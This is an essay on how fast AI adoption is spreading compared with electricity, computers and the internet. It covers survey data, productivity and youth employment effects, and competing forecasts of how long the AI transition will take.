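Something similar seems to have happened with computers. Esposito and Zhang compare industries by how exposed their occupations were to automation patents. By 1982, firms that already existed in 1977 had lost more jobs in the more exposed industries. For a typical difference in exposure, the extra loss was about 5 percent of 1978 employment. New firms had offset less than a fifth of this extra loss. By 1998 they appeared to have offset nearly two thirds, but the later estimates are too uncertain to establish this. Across the whole economy, firms that first hired in 1978 or later employed 42 percent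 of workers on company payrolls by 1998.

The rest of the delay comes from how governments collect statistics. When a firm lays off an employee, the job soon disappears from payroll data, but founders working without a salary and most freelancers don't appear there. Statisticians may also record a new kind of work under an old job title until they update their classifications. Esposito and Zhang estimate that if new work takes one to three years on average to enter payroll records, their gradual dip of 0.23 percent would look like a dip of 0.6 to 1 percent, and the recovery would appear one to five years late.

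Job losses don't always appear early, however. The weavers' pay began to fall more than a decade before the number of weaving jobs did.

### Booms and crashes

Investment in a new technology often comes in a rush, well before most of the benefits. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines ahead of their rivals. When they tried to sell more bonds than investors wanted, many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's largest banks, which led to the panic of 1873. The tracks remained, and railways eventually produced large returns for the economy. Internet companies followed a similar course in the late 1990s. Many went bankrupt after share prices collapsed, and in the following years Google and Facebook found ways to make money from advertising.

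The clearest example in share prices from the transition to electricity is radio, an industry that electricity made possible. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*. Even adjusted for dividends, the price didn't recover until the 1960s, when the company made most of its money from television.

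But electricity doesn't fit a simple sequence of boom, crash and later use. Factories had already electrified most of their power, and their productivity had surged, before the crash of 1929. The economic historian Alexander Field, whose work Vickers and Ziebarth summarise, considers the period that followed, from 1929 to 1941, the most technologically progressive of its length in American history. The internet crash also came in the middle of the productivity boom from computers. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to how far a transition has progressed.

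Not every technology has a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare 58 technologies with and without bubbles, and argue that bubbles depend on uncertainty about the technology, a compelling story, inexperienced investors and companies whose shares are a bet on that technology alone. Infrastructure built during a bubble may also become redundant, as many canals did after railways were built.

A bubble may even speed up a transition by funding projects that cautious investors wouldn't. *The Bubble Triangle*, a book chapter on the causes of bubbles, cites the venture capitalist William Janeway, who argues that several useful technologies would not have been developed without a bubble. How much a crash slows adoption depends on its cause. EconoFact suggests that AI companies could struggle to earn enough to repay their investors while the firms that use AI continue to benefit. In that case, adoption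 could keep rising through the crash. If AI proves less useful than expected, investment and adoption would probably slow together.

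## AI adoption so far compared with earlier technologies

In spring 2026, 45 percent of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for work. To judge whether that is fast, Esposito and Zhang compare AI with earlier technologies at the same age, counting from each technology's first usable product. For AI, they count from GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, so AI was seven years old in spring 2026.

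| Technology | Clock starts | Use at about year seven |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power line from Niagara Falls, 1896 | 10% of factory power (year 8) |
| Personal computers | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | 25% of workers used a computer at work (year 7) |
| Internet | Opening to commerce, 1995 | 42% of workers used it at work (years 6 and 8) |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 45% of workers use it for work (year 7) |

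AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the computer, which took 16 years to reach 46 percent of workers. The electricity figure is only a rough guide, because it measures horsepower instead of people.

The US figure for AI comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), a quarterly series that began at 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024. The economists ask people in an online survey, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" People can answer yes whether they use it once a month or all day. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a comparable rate in South Korea, where 52 percent of workers use generative AI for work.

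### Two Census series that don't join

Firms report much less use than workers do. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of businesses with employees used AI in September 2023 and 10 percent in October 2025. The share was 17 percent a month later and 24 percent by October 2026.

The four figures show a jump in late 2025 because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until October 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and from November it asked about "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could have answered no in October and yes in November. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, which therefore accounts for about a third of the apparent 20-point rise since 2023.

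Multiplying the older figures by 1.7 wouldn't solve the problem. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that the new question raised reported use by 47 percent in professional services but by 159 percent in manufacturing. The right multiplier therefore depends on each industry's share of AI use, and those shares have changed because use has grown faster in some industries than in others.

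AI use rose in both series, by about 3 percentage points a year under the narrow question and by about 7 points in the first eleven months of the broad one. More than half of the 7-point increase came after May 2026, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use between 17 and 20 percent from December to May.

Firm size also affects the figures. Among American firms with at least 250 employees, which provide more than half of the country's jobs, 37 percent used AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives put the employment-weighted share at 78 percent. Differences in who answered probably explain part of the gap, as they do for McKinsey's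 88 percent. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32 percent, so much of the gap must have other causes. Allen raises the possibility that executives now feel pressure to say they use AI.

Esposito and Zhang note that the 24 percent of firms using AI is close to the 25 percent of workers who used computers in 1984. I don't think the similarity means much, because a firm counts as a user even if only a few of its employees use AI.

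### Other starting dates

GPT-2 isn't an ideal counterpart to the first PCs, because few people outside AI research ever used it, whereas shops sold those computers to the public. Two other dates are at least as reasonable. One is the breakthrough in 2012, when the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition system, convinced many researchers that large neural networks worked. The other is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which was the first generative AI product that the general public used.

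The computer's history has three matching stages: the microprocessor in 1971, the first mass-market PCs in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981.

| AI's clock starts | AI's age in spring 2026 | Matching start for computers | Computer use at work at about that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 13.5 years | Microprocessor, 1971 | 25% (year 13) |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 7 years | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | 25% (year 7) |
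| ChatGPT, 2022 | 3.5 years | IBM PC, 1981 | 25% (year 3) |

All three rows match AI to the same 1984 computer survey, because AI and computers both happened to take about six years to go from breakthrough to first product and about four more to reach a mass-market standard. The comparison with computers is therefore the same from any of the three dates, as long as both technologies are measured from the same stage.

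Measuring AI and computers from different stages of development can make either look faster. AI took three and a half years from the release of ChatGPT to reach 45 percent of workers, while computers took 16 years from the first PCs to reach 46 percent, which makes AI look more than four times as fast. Counting AI from AlexNet and computers from the IBM PC gives 13.5 years for AI and 12 for computers, which makes AI look slightly slower.

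How AI adoption compares with the internet's depends on the start date chosen for AI. AI is about level with the internet if counted from GPT-2, but far ahead if counted from ChatGPT. Only 16 percent of workers used the internet at work two years after it opened to commercial use, and 26 percent did after five years.

An early comparison, counting from ChatGPT's release, was less favorable to AI. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reported that 28 percent of workers used generative AI after two years, similar to the 25 percent who used computers three years after the IBM PC's release. By the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the share using AI was 41 percent.

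The technologies can also be compared by how fast their use grew each year, which doesn't require choosing a starting date. Between 2024 and 2026, AI use at work rose from 33 to 45 percent, or about 7 points a year. Computer use rose from 37 to 46 percent between 1989 and 1993, or about 2 points a year. Internet use rose from 26 to 42 percent between 2000 and 2001. So AI is spreading about three times as fast as computers did at a similar level of use, but more slowly than the internet did at its fastest.

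### What AI inherited

AI spread this quickly partly because users already had most of what they needed. In 1984 few people could use a computer at work unless their employer bought one. In 2022 an office worker already had a computer, a browser and an internet connection, and could try ChatGPT for free. AI companies could also reach customers through existing cloud computing, which lets firms rent computing power over the internet instead of buying machines.

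About 40 to 45 percent of American adults used generative AI five to six years after the release of GPT-2. Home computers took 22 years to reach a similar share of households, and electric service took 26, but households first had to buy a computer or have their homes wired.

Firms that had relied more on remote work later adopted generative AI faster, according to a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC, described in Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The researchers suggest that remote work had pushed these firms to put their procedures into digital documents, which made the tasks easier to automate. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) also links remote work to AI adoption, and treats companies' existing cloud systems as infrastructure that helps them adopt AI.

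The comparison is fair for predicting how soon workers will try the next AI tool, because the existing phones and networks that helped AI spread will still be there. But AI's faster spread doesn't show that AI is more useful than the computer, or that firms will reorganise around it sooner. The internet is a fairer comparison for those questions, since it also ran on machines and telephone lines that many people already had.

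Earlier technologies didn't supply everything AI needs. Gary Rivlin explains in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, carried by Mint, that a company also needs the right data, permissions, safeguards and defined roles for the people who oversee the system. Companies usually have to build all this from scratch, because their systems and workflows differ. AI developers also need far more computing capacity than existed in 2022. Private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025.

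### From trying a tool to changing the work

The share of people who use AI for work is a poor guide to how much of their work involves it. The table combines figures from Allen and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which use the same American survey.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it in the past week | 39% |
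| Workers who used it daily (November 2025) | 12% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 2.2% |

A saving of 2.2 percent of work hours is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. Workers estimated these savings themselves, so the figure is approximate. In late 2024, people used AI in about 4.1 percent of work hours and it saved about 1.6 percent of work hours. Both figures have risen since then.

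Executives don't use AI much more intensively. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 35 percent used it for up to an hour a week and another 29 percent for one to five hours.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, but for any given task, no more than 70 percent of the people who do it use AI.

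People who do the same task differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. The task accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in use. Adding the identity of the worker raises this to 44 percent, because some people use AI for much more of their work than others do. Age, sex, race and education add very little.

Part of the reason may be that people learn from experience. Among current users who do similar work, those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7. Early users may just be keener, so Bick and colleagues also compared workers whose other tasks differed in how popular AI is for them. A 10-point rise in AI use on a worker's other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the task in question. If learning explains this, existing users will keep using AI for more tasks even if no new workers take it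 up.

None of these surveys measures how many firms have redesigned their work around AI. Rivlin illustrates the difference between adding AI to a process and redesigning it with an insurance claim for a minor car accident. Insurers typically use AI to speed up the paperwork but keep every layer of review. In a redesigned process, AI would assess the damage from the customer's photographs, approve the claim and trigger payment almost at once. Insurers that only speed up the paperwork are like factories that bought electric motors but kept their shafts and belts.

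Software development has changed the most. Rivlin reports that many engineers now describe what they want in plain English and leave the coding to AI. In other fields, he finds that AI use is widespread, but employees use it for summaries and drafts while their jobs stay much the same. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of how firms use ChatGPT, similarly concludes that adopting AI is only the first step in deploying it and that firms are still learning where it belongs in their work.

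### Productivity and jobs

American output per hour outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The latest figure is above the earlier average but slightly below the more recent one, which covers a period that began three years before ChatGPT. The 3.6 percent in The Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, which is a much noisier measure than growth over a full year.

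AI could still have contributed to productivity growth. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that AI saved 1.62 percent of work hours in early 2025 and 2.16 percent a year later. If workers had turned all of the additional time saved into output, it would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth that year, several times the 0.09 points Arnon projects for 2027. But workers may overestimate the time they save or spend some of it on breaks, so half a point is probably too high.

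GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the same quarter. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes part of the upward revision to business investment, mostly related to AI. This spending raises GDP while companies build data centres and install equipment, whether or not the firms that use AI become more productive.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less-exposed occupations. The gap was 16 percent in the study's November 2025 version. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

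Critics offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues had tried to control for other economic shocks.

The French study found a similar pattern in hiring. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, and by 8 percent in the least exposed. Fewer young people also left permanent jobs, which helps explain why hiring could fall so far without a matching fall in employment. Firms that used AI intensively showed no statistically significant drop in total employment compared with others. The researchers measured how intensively firms used AI only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so they can't tell whether AI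 caused the gap.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after adoption. These findings could be compatible if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, which would affect young people looking for work first and hardly change the average worker's pay and hours.

### Why the record fits both a slow and a fast transition

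Earlier technologies had very different productivity records at age seven. By Esposito and Zhang's dating, electricity was seven in 1903, almost two decades before factory productivity surged. Personal computers were seven in 1984, about a decade before they lifted productivity. The internet was seven in 2002, in the middle of a productivity boom, though much of that boom came from earlier investment in computers. Productivity growth has been ordinary in AI's seventh year, as one would expect if firms need another twenty years to reorganise. One would also expect this if firms are reorganising now and the gains are a few years away, because the cost of redesign holds down measured productivity at first.

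Data on use can't settle the matter either, because nobody knows how much work people will eventually do with AI. The share of work hours in which people use it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in about seven quarters. The table is based on logistic curves fitted to those two figures, one for each of three possible final shares.

| Final share of work hours | 10–90 duration | Use reaches 90% of its final level |
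|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 years | 2029 |
| 30% | 15 years | 2038 |
| 60% | 16 years | 2042 |

The same two figures are consistent with either a small transition that is more than half over or a large one that has barely begun. Better AI could also make growth faster than any of these curves show. The curves describe only use, which may increase well before reorganisation happens.

Employment totals are also inconclusive, since a gradual effect would be too small to see in them. Esposito and Zhang expect any difference to appear first within occupations and in the hiring of beginners, so the gap among young workers may be an early sign of a larger change. But if interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom caused the gap, it is not evidence of the speed of the AI transition.

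The adoption record so far rules out the fastest predictions, in which giving everyone a chatbot would transform national productivity within three or four years. It is much weaker evidence about newer systems. Surveys count a worker who asks a chatbot to tidy an email the same as one who gives an AI agent a week's worth of programming. Chatbots have been spreading since 2022, but agents that can do that programming are much newer, and few firms have had time to reorganise around them.

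## Whether the causes of past delay apply to AI

Six causes slowed the adoption of electricity and computers: immature technology, cost, old equipment that still worked, the need to redesign work, scarce skills, and rules. All six affect AI to some degree, but several are now much weaker, mostly in work that people do on computers.

### Immaturity and cost

Like steam, AI is good enough for some jobs and not for others, and its usual shortcoming is reliability. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly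 copy doctors' own diagnoses.

Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to improve a system slowly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours because it could learn by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more places and collect more data. Their progress took over two decades because each step had to be safe.

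Cost should be a weaker obstacle for AI than it was for steam, because computing keeps getting cheaper, while steam power for Lancashire mills got no cheaper for thirty years. If the cost of automating a task fell tenfold a year, for example, automation that cost ten times as much as a person's labor at the start would cost the same after one year.

But firms keep giving AI harder jobs, which need more computing. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) points out that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that AI agents do. If that pattern continues, AI's cost advantage will be smallest on the last tasks it learns, even as the price of each task falls.

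### Old capital and redesign

Factory owners kept their line shafts because the old equipment still worked. The nearest equivalent in an office is old software, which AI coding agents could make much easier to replace. Suppose a large program would once have taken a whole team a year or two to rewrite, and one engineer supervising AI agents could do it in three and a half months. The rewrite would be roughly three to seven times as fast.

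AI is unusually well suited to rewriting a program, because the old program shows what the new one has to do. An insurer that wants to reorganise how it handles claims has no such example to copy, so its managers first have to agree on what the new process should be.

Narayanan makes this point about software in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it, fitting it into a customer's systems and answering for it if it fails. Each takes about a third of the work. If AI did the middle third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer's output would rise to

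$$\frac{1}{1 - \tfrac{1}{3}} = 1.5$$

times its old level. That is a large gain, but it still leaves two thirds of the job. AI already writes most code, and Narayanan says that the number of employed software engineers is still growing and that deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the time saved. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that this may only reflect the current stage of the technology. New companies designed around AI might hand over much of the deciding and checking as well, perhaps within three to ten years.

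Physical equipment is harder to replace than software. Even forecasters who expect a very fast transition accept that there are more barriers in industry, where firms may have to build robots and refit factories.

### Skills and rules

Chatbots are easy to use, but using them well takes practice. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks a model automatically, so users no longer had to learn when to choose a thinking model themselves.

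A harder problem is knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular company really handles an unhappy customer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will have to learn this separately in each industry, and for complex tasks in each organisation. Privacy rules and trade secrets may also prevent it from using what it learned at one firm to help another.

Rules can delay a technology by a few months or by decades. For example, a regulator could let an AI system prescribe acne creams in three stages. A doctor would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. If patients signed up quickly, the AI could pass through all three stages within months, though a riskier drug would presumably need a longer trial. Air traffic control, by contrast, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although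 the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are well known.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor believe these obstacles will keep AI on roughly the schedule of electricity and computers. They call AI a "normal" technology, by which they mean that it resembles electricity, not that its effects will be small. They divide its progress into four stages:

- **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
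- **Innovation:** companies turn those methods into products.
- **Adoption:** a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
- **Diffusion:** use spreads through society, and organisations, laws and norms change to fit it.

The stages form a loop, since developers often learn what to fix only once people are using a product. Speeding up invention alone therefore does little to speed up the whole process. Narayanan and Kapoor found evidence of this in about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because newer methods are harder to test and explain.

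They expect the loop to be slowest where AI has to discover something new about people. Testing a drug or an economic policy requires experiments on people, and they think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly.

Their argument doesn't assume that AI will stop improving. They wrote in September 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. This protects the argument from the kind of failed prediction that has embarrassed many sceptics, but also makes it hard to test. They say the transition will take "decades", but give no end date or probabilities.

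### The argument that AI breaks the pattern

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, makes two arguments for a fast transition.

The first is that AI can adapt to existing work. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay the developer, hire technicians and train its doctors. But a doctor can ask a chatbot whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems, much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal. The reply cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It concludes that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted,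 and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked mainly at the most cautious.

Competition could strengthen this effect. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that companies willing to ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, might use AI to outcompete careful rivals. Countries with few regulations could do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these figures measure access and occasional use. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. This is a good answer to the claim that AI had already transformed medicine, but a weaker one to a prediction about future AI, because an assistant that could take over a whole case would give doctors and hospitals a much stronger reason to change.

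The second argument rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research to build better AI. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using their own models, so the usual obstacles to adoption hardly apply to them. The resulting systems could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading bureaucracies to simplify their procedures.

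The group also disputes that learning from experience has to be slow. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades only because past AI learned inefficiently. An AI that learned as quickly as a capable new employee could pick up a company's unwritten habits in weeks. This is the group's most effective reply, because much of the case for a transition lasting decades depends on slow learning.

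Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that many of the limits on the speed of an AI transition lie outside the AI. Better drug design, for example, can't make side effects appear sooner or oblige a regulator to approve the drug. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

AI that can do its own integration would reduce two past causes of delay, the cost of redesign and the shortage of skills, because it could write the software, convert the records and train the staff. An electric motor, by contrast, could not rearrange a factory. But redesign also requires agreement among people who may lose status or jobs, and a more capable AI wouldn't automatically have the authority to settle their disputes.

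### Where the two camps agree, and what changed in 2026

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology, and industries will hand over tasks to it gradually, until "strong AGI" arrives. This means AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do almost everything those people do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the comparison with normal technology will have failed.

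Much of the public dispute about how fast AI will spread is therefore about when AI will reach given levels of capability. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

They also doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from use in the real world, so diffusion partly determines when it arrives. A forecaster who takes the AI Futures Project's date for AGI and adds several decades for diffusion is combining incompatible theories, because the first assumes that AGI arrives before it spreads, while the second holds that AI has to spread before anything like AGI can exist.

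Both camps have since revised their views. The three median dates in the joint statement were already two to four years later than in April 2025. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75 percent by July.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. But in November they founded a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay had treated as a side issue. In the organisation's first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. The three researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks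 and its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly.

Another question is which bottlenecks can be removed. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, computer simulations and different approval procedures might speed up testing. The length of the transition would then depend partly on policy, which an average of past transitions cannot account for.

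### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in April 2025 that AI would most likely take about 20 years to automate all remote work. He gave a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten years. His estimate includes both the time needed to develop better AI and the time needed to put it to work.

Erdil first estimates how much the world pays for work that can be done remotely. Labour receives about 60 percent of American GDP, and jobs that people can do remotely account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling up to the world and allowing for fewer remote jobs elsewhere gives roughly $20 trillion. He then calculates that the annual revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate.

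He doesn't expect such growth to last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but growth then slowed about tenfold. In his central projection, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling. The effect is large. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the last, seven doublings take

$$1 + \frac{1}{0.7} + \frac{1}{0.7^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{0.7^6} \approx 26 \text{ years}$$

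instead of seven.

A second calculation, based on computing power, gives a similar date. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, then in 20 years AI will have about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. Erdil considers this a reasonable point for AI work to overtake human work. The estimate of the brain's computing power and the spending figure are both very uncertain, so the two methods may agree partly by luck.

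Erdil disagrees with the AI Futures Project mainly about self-improvement. He thinks AI research needs experiments and real-world data as well as clever researchers, so automating the researchers wouldn't be enough. Without a large increase in computing, he gives AI software progress only about a 10 percent chance of accelerating tenfold within a decade. But once AI has automated much of the economy, he expects growth to accelerate sharply, because the extra output can pay for more chips. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement is real but won't cause a sudden takeoff.

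### Alexander's gaps between stages

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, separates the arrival of AGI from its spread. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034. The table shows how long after AGI he expects each later stage to arrive.

| From AGI until | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
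|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI is clearly smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The first row is unusually useful because it gives a transition length with a stated start and end. To reach the ten-year median, Alexander started from the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after it became invaluable for them. He shortened that because AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, such as company revenue. Ten years is a judgement, and revenue can grow quickly without AI replacing many workers.

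His main reason for a shorter gap is that AGI could manage its own introduction. Companies that bought computers needed technicians, security experts and special software, but AGI could do that work itself and even plan staff training. He thinks the gap could be longer mainly because of regulation, which accounts for nearly all the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. He notes that regulation delayed Waymo's self-driving taxis by only about five years, and he expects success in unregulated jobs to help AI win approval in regulated ones.

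Treating AI as one more case like steam, electricity and computing gave only about a 9 percent chance of a transition in under ten years, while Alexander puts the chance at 50 percent. Part of the difference comes from his later starting point, since the historical transitions were measured from when the technologies still needed years of improvement.

The second row adds a complication with little historical precedent. Alexander expects AI to surpass the best human experts before AGI has finished spreading, so firms would still be adapting to one kind of AI when a much more capable kind arrived. If he is right, the later part of the transition could be faster than the start, and a forecast based on the first few years would underestimate its speed.

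AI researchers seem to expect a far longer gap than Alexander's ten years. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. This 69-year gap is longer partly because the survey asked about all labour rather than half of knowledge work. The wording of such questions can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

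### Calculating a length from a model

Economists can also estimate how long an AI transition will take without using past transitions. They make assumptions about how fast AI improves, which tasks it can do at each level of capability and how much investors spend, then calculate when AI will do most of the work.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computing it takes to automate them. In a simple version of this idea, the hardest task needs $10^N$ times as much computing as the easiest, and the computing available to AI, adjusted for better software, grows by a factor of $10^g$ each year. Automation then takes *N*/*g* years from the first task to the last.

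| Hardest task compared with easiest | Computing grows tenfold a year | Computing grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A million times as much computing | 6 years | 13 years |
| A trillion times as much computing | 12 years | 25 years |

The range of difficulty across tasks matters as much as the growth of computing, and it is much harder to measure. If there is no hardest task, automation never finishes. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also lets investment respond to automation. As AI automates more work, output rises and investors can spend more on computing, which allows further automation. The length of the transition then depends heavily on how much investors are willing to spend before the returns arrive.

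Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, define the transition by two levels of AI productivity. At the first, AI becomes cheap enough to compete with the workers it can replace. At the second, it has displaced all of them from the production of ordinary goods and services. Between the two, workers gradually move into producing AI. Dividing the second level by the first gives the improvement that the whole transition requires:

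$$R = \left(\frac{k + c\,s}{(1-c)\,k}\right)^{c}$$

Here *c* is the weight of specialists, such as machine-learning engineers, in producing AI. In the rest of the economy, *k* is the weight of those same specialists and *s* is the weight of the work that AI can replace. With illustrative values of 0.2 for *k* and 0.4 for *s*, the results are:

| Weight of specialists in producing AI | Improvement needed | If AI productivity doubles yearly | If it grows 10% a year |
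|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 year | 7 years |
| 0.8 | 7.8 times | 3 years | 22 years |

Jackson and Kanik find that the more AI production depends on specialists, the longer the transition lasts, because other industries compete for the same people. If it required no specialists, the switch would happen at once. They also find that a monopoly would slow the transition, since a single supplier would charge more for AI and produce less of it.

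The model has no calendar dates, so any length in years comes from an assumed rate of improvement. It also assumes that firms use AI as soon as it is profitable and that workers change jobs without delay. It therefore leaves out redesign, training and rules, which caused much of the delay in past transitions, so the lengths in the table are probably too short for a real economy.

Errors in a model's inputs can shift its forecast by decades. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors forecast compared growth in computing power with the amount AGI might need, and centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten later judged most of its premises impressively accurate but its date about twenty years too late.

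### What forecasters have underestimated

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

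| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
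| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment | None of any size yet (most forecasters) | None of any size yet |

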